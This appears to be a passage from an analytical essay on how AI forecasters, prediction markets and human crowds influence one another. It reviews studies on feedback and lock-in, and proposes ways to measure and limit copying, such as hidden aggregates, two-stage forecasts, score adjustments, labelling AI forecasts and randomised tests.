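These results concern training in which nothing outside the loop identifies the errors. Forecasts, however, can eventually be checked against what happened. Suppose web articles give an 80% chance to a type of event that happens 60% of the time. A model that imitates the articles will learn to forecast 80%. One that minimises its Brier score on resolved questions will learn to forecast 60%, which has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for 80%. About 25 independent questions are enough to distinguish a 20-point error from luck, but doing so for a five-point error takes nearly 400.

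A developer who trains a model on past market questions can use either the outcome or the market price as the right answer. Training of this kind seems to help. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Turtel and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on Polymarket data narrows but does not close the gap between language models and superforecasters.

Prices are a less noisy guide to an event's probability than outcomes are. If an event has a 60% chance, its outcome, counted as 0 or 100%, is at least 40 points away from that probability, while the price may be only a few points off. But a model that learns from prices also learns any bias that traders share. The table shows the typical error of a model that estimates the event's probability by averaging either outcomes or prices. It assumes that prices for this type of event are five points too high on average, with an additional random error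 of about ten points.

| Resolved questions | Error after learning from outcomes | Error after learning from prices |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |

Prices are the better training data up to about 90 questions. After that, nearly all of the remaining error comes from the traders' bias, which more data can't remove. If the model's users then trade on its forecasts, they help keep the price five points too high, and the next model trains on that price.

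Douven set models' weights from outcomes, while ForecastBench originally scored unresolved questions against the crowd's forecasts, which would have taught a model trained on those scores to imitate the crowd. Outcomes have the drawback of arriving late. A model can learn from the results of last month's elections, but nobody will know for years whether a forecast for 2040 was right.

Training on outcomes doesn't remove the influence of market prices if the model sees them in its prompts. The model learns to weight prices by how reliable they were when its training questions were open. If AI forecasts later make up more of the price, the model will give prices too much weight until developers retrain it on newer outcomes. When a forecast has changed the event, the outcome is no longer an independent check on that forecast.

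### Biases that pass through people

A model can influence its successors through people who adopt its judgments and express them in their own words. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested part of this process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad than happy, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time.

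A new set of people then judged other groups of faces and saw the model's answer after giving each of their own. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% beforehand to 56% on average, and to 61% by the end. Because they answered first each time, they weren't copying the model's answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

The model exaggerated the bias because it had to answer either "sad" or "happy". When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. Always giving the more common label is the most accurate strategy for a system that can't tell the groups apart. A forecaster that gives probabilities would do best under the Brier score by answering 53%, so it would repeat the bias without enlarging it. The analogy with AI forecasters is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

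In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that was typically 25 points too high raised their own estimates by about two points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the image model on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they observed only one pass through the loop and couldn't see whether errors would grow over many rounds.

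Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what could happen over many rounds. A group of people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each with some random error, and tell an AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats that report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief. If there are n people, the AI gives weight a to each person's confidence, and each person gives weight b to the AI's, then one trip around the loop multiplies existing confidence by

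n × a × b

If the multiplier is less than 1, everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is more than 1, confidence based on the earliest measurements grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. The multiplier resembles the feedback gain in the averaging model, but here people add the AI's confidence to their own, as in the model where forecasters multiply the odds.

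The threshold seems easy to cross largely because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged that confidence instead, a would be 1/100 and the multiplier would equal b, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves for a false belief to take hold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. Forecasts with a deadline are also protected because people can eventually see who was wrong.

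Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, each holding an opinion on a disputed topic from Reddit. The copies repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one extreme. On the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale. Some agreement was inevitable, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more surprising, since simple averaging would have left the group near the middle.

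For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, variety appeared lower after updates on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two.

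This is weak evidence of lock-in. An update may change what people use a chatbot for, and WildChat doesn't record what they believe. Even if their beliefs did become more alike, that could be because they had learned something true from the model.

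## Ways to measure and limit the feedback

The simplest way to weaken the feedback loop is to hide the public aggregate until the AI forecaster has answered, so that it can't copy the number. Metaculus has done this since its first bot tournament in 2024, mainly to keep the contest fair. It explained at the time that a bot that copied the crowd forecast would score extremely well without being able to reason.

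### Hiding the aggregate

In the 2024 tournament, Metaculus kept each question open for 24 hours and hid the Community Prediction throughout. By spring 2026, it had cut the window to an hour and a half. Ten professionals answered a third of the same questions in a private tournament. They had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half. Neither group could see the other's forecasts, which protects the comparison between people and bots. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so those forecasts weren't independent of each other.

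A site can hide only the forecasts it controls. Metaculus's 2024 rules let bots use any publicly available forecast, including those on other platforms. The organisers made this less useful by favouring questions that didn't appear on other sites. They also proposed giving a repeated question a weight of ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time and so on, partly because bots answering a repeat could copy earlier forecasts. A question asked four times would then count about as much as two separate questions.

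Hiding the crowd forecast causes problems outside a tournament. A crowd forecast of whether a bank will fail this week may be useless if it stays hidden for a day. A market can't hide its price, since traders need to know what they are paying. The AI forecaster also loses information, and the system that Alur and colleagues tested was less accurate without the market price.

### Worse forecasts, better average

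Hiding other people's forecasts from forecasters can make individual forecasts less accurate while making their average more accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) tested this on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. Users could normally see each other's forecasts before entering their own. In 2015 the site hid those forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies, but left the Wall Street consensus visible. Da and Huang paired each of these "blind" forecasts with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the full page. This gave them at least 15 pairs for each of 103 earnings announcements.

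Individual blind forecasts missed by about a fifth of a cent more per share, a small difference compared with users' typical miss of 11 cents. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. If hiding made no difference, the chance that the blind average would be closer in 62 or more cases would be only about 2%.

A simple identity explains how both results can be true:

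squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Suppose that seeing the crowd's forecasts cuts forecasters' average squared error from 100 to 80 and the variance of their forecasts from 90 to 65. Forecasters are typically more accurate, but the squared error of the average forecast, which equals the average squared error minus the variance, has risen from 10 to 15. On Estimize, forecasts varied about 11% less when users could see the crowd's forecasts.

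In a pilot covering 13 companies, users could revise their blind forecasts as soon as the page reappeared. The average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual figure for ten companies, the average of the revised forecasts was closer for two, and the two averages tied for one. Eleven of the 13 differences were half a cent or less, although Da and Huang call the findings compelling. For the drug company Gilead, the blind average was almost three cents worse. Across all 13 companies, both averages missed by 22.9 cents.

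Estimize began hiding forecasts from all users in November 2015. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time after the switch. Other changes on the site could explain some of the rise, but the researchers also found a rise when they compared announcements with similar numbers of forecasts. The improvement was smallest for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

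The crowd also tended to follow users whose forecasts attracted many views, though these users were no more accurate than others. The crowd could follow a well-known AI forecaster in the same way, and hiding its forecast would prevent that.

### Does social influence harm a crowd?

Laboratory studies conflict on whether people should see one another's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or neither. Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. It also made the students more confident.

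Becker and Brackbill found the opposite in 2017, that social influence reliably improves a crowd's estimate if everyone has a similar number of connections. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement. By the identity above, if the spread fell and the group's error stayed the same, individual students must have become more accurate. A later analysis of the Zurich data confirmed that they had.

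The proposed reason for the improvement is that people with accurate estimates tend to be more confident and so change them less. Suppose the right answer is 60, one person says 60 and another says 90. If the first doesn't move and the second moves halfway toward 60, their average improves from 75 to 67.5. But when one person is connected to everyone else, the result depends mostly on that person's accuracy. In the experiments, groups like this were as likely to get worse as to get better.

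*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. When a few people guess far too high, they distort a simple average, and giving one person extra influence can help because that person is unlikely to be one of the extreme guessers. Without such extreme guesses, equal influence works better. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so extreme guesses should distort their average less, which favours equal influence. Influence is highly unequal when everyone reads the same AI forecast, or when forty of the accounts in a crowd median run the same model.

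The order in which people answer may partly explain why the laboratory and Estimize results disagree. In the laboratory, everyone first answered independently. On Estimize, later users could see the crowd's forecast before recording their own, so the average might never include their private information. In the pilot, users recorded a blind forecast first, and seeing the crowd's forecast afterwards did not change the average error.

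### Asking twice

Asking a forecaster for one forecast before showing it the price and another afterwards preserves its independent information while still letting it use the price. The Delphi method similarly asks experts for their answers, shows them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then asks them again. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) cites earlier evidence that this kind of feedback makes estimates more accurate.

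Suppose the market price is 70%, and an AI forecaster answers 60% before seeing it and 66% afterwards. Publishing both answers shows readers that the forecaster's own evidence supports 60%, so they can average that with the price and give the two equal weight. A reader who saw only the 66% and averaged it with the price would get 68%. That gives the forecaster's own evidence a weight of one fifth, because the forecaster had already moved six of the ten points towards the price.

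A forecasting site could build its crowd forecast from only each forecaster's first answer. In the averaging model, this sets the feedback gain to zero because no forecaster's contribution depends on the last published value. A market can't do the same, since people will sensibly trade on their second answers.

Two-stage forecasting suits AI better than people because an operator can run a fresh copy of a model that has never been shown yesterday's price, while a person who saw it can't forget it. The main drawbacks are that it takes roughly twice the computing and that the first answer may not be independent. In the Estimize pilot, revisions typically moved forecasts about halfway to the crowd's, so publishing only the revised forecasts would have discarded much of the difference between users' own views and the crowd's.

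### Blocking market sites

Leaving the market price out of the prompt isn't enough if a system searches the web, because it may find the odds itself. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest market sites, and their system still forecast well. On 64 live markets that resolved within days, it scored 0.100 without seeing the price, compared with 0.111 for the market (lower is better), but 64 markets are too few to establish that the system was better.

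Blocking a market's website doesn't block newspapers that quote its odds. An operator could have another model remove such sentences from the search results, but it would probably miss some. Alur and colleagues used a model for a similar task, screening search results for information from after the forecast date. When they checked 502 results by hand, they found that the model had caught 16 of the 25 leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean results. Odds may be easier to recognise than later facts, but some sentences convey them without giving a number, such as "traders are now almost certain".

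Old pages can also contain new information. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about a company's shares as of July 2024 and got a price from July 2025, which came from a live display on a web page. If news sites embed live market odds in the same way, excluding recently published articles won't keep current odds out of the search results.

### Subtracting what everyone knows

When forecasters have seen the same information, an aggregator can try to remove the excess weight that information gets. In 2019 the researchers Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a method called pivoting, in which each person gives a forecast and a guess at the average of the others' forecasts.

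Suppose many forecasters have read the same article, which points to 80%. Each has also done private research that deserves as much weight as the article, and this research points to 60% on average. Their average forecast is therefore 70%. The article has half the weight in that average, although it is only one piece of evidence among many.

Now suppose they guess what the others will say. Someone who forecasts 70% knows that the others have read the article, and her best guess is that their research points to 70%. She therefore expects their average to be halfway between 80% and 70%, or 75%. The group's average guess is also 75%, five points above its average forecast. This gap shows that the shared article is pulling the forecasts up. The simplest version of pivoting moves the average forecast the same distance in the other direction:

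70 − (75 − 70) = 65%

An aggregator who knows that the article had half the weight in each forecast can remove its influence completely. The article's figure must be 2 × 75 − 70, or 80%, and the average of the private research must be 2 × 70 − 80, or 60%. But this magnifies errors, so if the average forecast is one point too high, the result is three points too high. The full correction also makes sense only in a large group, where errors in private research mostly cancel.

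Pivoting requires forecasters to know what the others have seen and to reason about it correctly. If the shared information is a price shown to the AI forecasters, an aggregator can subtract it directly, but only with an estimate of how much weight each forecaster gave it. Running each model once with the price and once without it would provide that estimate.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, is for questions with a fixed set of answers. People answer the question and predict how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 65% of a group says that a bill will pass, but people predicted, on average, that 80% would say so. "No" got 35% of the answers when people expected 20%, so the method picks "no". This works if some people know about an obstacle,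 such as a procedural vote, and also know that most others haven't heard of it.

In its inventors' tests, which included questions on general knowledge and medical diagnosis, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. Those questions already had answers that some people could know. The method is less suited to events that nobody can foresee, and it picks an answer rather than giving a probability. It would probably also fail with copies of one AI model, because if every copy gives the same answer and predicts that the others will too, no answer is more popular than predicted.

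### Rewarding what a forecast adds

Raw accuracy can reward copying, as the copier line on ForecastBench showed. A site could instead reward forecasters for improving on the market price, by subtracting the forecaster's squared error from the price's, so that a copy earns zero. If the price is 70% and the forecast is 80%, the forecaster earns 0.05 if the event happens and loses 0.15 if it doesn't. Even if the true chance is 80%, as forecast, the expected reward is only 0.01.

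That reward is hard to distinguish from luck. A forecaster who is right to differ from the price by ten points on every question would still need about 250 independent questions for the average reward to be two standard errors above zero. With a five-point advantage, it would take about 1,000. The site must also use the price at the moment of the forecast. Otherwise, a system shown a ten-day-old price can earn a reward by looking up the current one.

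Subtracting the market price's error from each forecaster's score doesn't change the rankings when everyone answers the same questions, because every score drops by the same amount. It also doesn't discourage honesty, as long as forecasters lose money or points when they do worse than the price. If the site only rewards them for beating the price, they gain by exaggerating their disagreements with the market.

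Estimize offers some evidence that this kind of reward encourages independent views. It awarded points to users who were more accurate than Wall Street and took points from those who were less accurate. Da and Huang found that users gave their private information more weight than was best for their accuracy. They can't show that the points caused this, because users may have been overconfident.

A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market price and still improve a mixture of the two, as Bridgewater's system did on busy markets. A site could therefore mix each forecast with the price and reward forecasters for how much the mixture improves on the price alone, but they would learn to exaggerate. If the forecast gets a weight of one third and the price is 70%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 75% would submit 85% so that the mixture comes out at 75%. Calculating each forecaster's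 weight afterwards from a long record would reduce this problem, but the site would have to wait for enough questions to resolve.

### Labelling AI forecasts

A site that labels AI forecasts can publish its aggregate with and without them. If 60 people have a median of 62% and 40 AI forecasters have a median of 75%, readers can see that the two groups disagree, which a single median would hide. Readers can't tell from the gap which group is right. If the gap suddenly closes without any news, one group may have started to follow the other.

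Tournaments can enforce labels because they control who enters. In 2024, Metaculus admitted only bot accounts to its AI tournament, allowed one bot per person or team, and required each bot to explain its forecasts. Prize winners also had to supply their code or describe how the bot worked. On an open site, someone can submit a chatbot's forecast from an ordinary account. The "human" median then includes AI forecasts, and the difference between the medians understates the AI's influence. Giving labelled forecasts less weight would encourage more operators to leave the label off.

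A site could look for unlabelled accounts whose forecasts repeatedly match a public AI forecaster's soon after it updates. But a person reading the same news may update to a similar figure at the same time. An AI service could make copying easier to detect by showing different users figures that differ randomly by a fraction of a point. If an account enters 71.3% soon after the service showed some users 71.3% and others 71.6%, and such matches recur on many questions, coincidence becomes unlikely, though a user who rounds the figure would escape detection.

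Leaving out AI forecasts would waste information. Suppose people and AI forecasters each typically miss by 10 points, with an error correlation of 0.5. Averaging the two groups reduces the typical miss to 8.7 points, so excluding the AI group makes it 1.3 points larger. The difference is greater if the AI forecasters are more accurate or their errors are less correlated with people's. Publishing one aggregate with the AI forecasts and one without avoids this loss of accuracy, but readers then have to decide which to trust.

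### Mixing models

Labels that name the underlying model would also show how varied a crowd is. Begin and colleagues urge market platforms to monitor the effective number of forecasters and to consider disclosing which models are trading. In their tests with small models, mixing Llama with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 raised the effective number of forecasters in a group of ten agents from 1.4 to about 2.3.

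Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised the effective number of independent answers from 1.57 to 2.05 with no loss of accuracy. Varying the randomness of their answers reduced the correlation between their errors almost as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A platform that rewarded only low correlation would therefore encourage forecasters to add noise. The copies were tested on trivia questions, so the improvements in forecasting could differ.

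Some forecasters already look for models that make different mistakes. The best open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament, which finished eleventh, combined several models and included Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with the others'. Metaculus did not test how much Grok contributed.

Measuring the effective number takes many resolved questions. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.4 over 100 questions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.22 to 0.55. If every pair in a group of ten had a correlation in that range, the effective number would be between 1.7 and 3.4. A developer can also replace its model before enough questions resolve, so the platform's estimate may not apply to the current group.

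### A randomised test for the loop

None of these methods shows how strong the feedback is on a particular site. To find out, the site could randomly change what AI forecasters see and measure what happens next. Rasooly and Rozzi did part of this by placing random bets on Manifold, but they recorded how market prices recovered, not how AI forecasters responded.

Suppose a crowd forecasting site supplies its median to AI forecasters through a data feed. It raises the displayed figure by five points for a random half of the questions and lowers it by five for the other half, without changing the real median. If AI forecasts in the two groups then differ by 6 points on average, the AI forecasters put a weight of 0.6 on the figure they were shown. If the next day's real medians differ by 1.2 points, the feedback gain is 0.12. Under the averaging model, AI forecasters and the people who copy them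 therefore make up about a fifth of the aggregate (0.12/0.6). This estimate includes unlabelled accounts, because the test measures how far the median moves regardless of which accounts moved it.

Copying is much easier to detect than the full loop. If AI forecasts normally change by about 10 points between rounds and the median by about 8, about 90 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference between AI forecasts, but detecting the 1.2-point difference between medians would take about 1,400. The site should also assign related questions to the same group. Otherwise, an AI forecaster could notice that the odds for a candidate and the candidate's party are inconsistent, or use the changed odds on one question to forecast the other.

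Showing false numbers is a drawback. The operators of the AI forecasters would have to agree in advance, and the site should leave out questions such as bank failures, where a forecast can affect the event. The site could avoid false numbers by displaying the median of a randomly chosen half of the crowd and labeling it as such. With 40 forecasters whose answers typically vary by 15 points, the medians of two random halves will typically differ by about 6 points. Because this difference is random, it can serve as the nudge.

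For a third group of questions, the site could hide the median from AI forecasters completely, to test whether the feedback does any harm. If hiding it made individual AI forecasts worse but the aggregate better, as happened on Estimize, the site would have a reason to keep it hidden. If both became worse, that would mean seeing the median helps accuracy more than the loss of independence hurts it.
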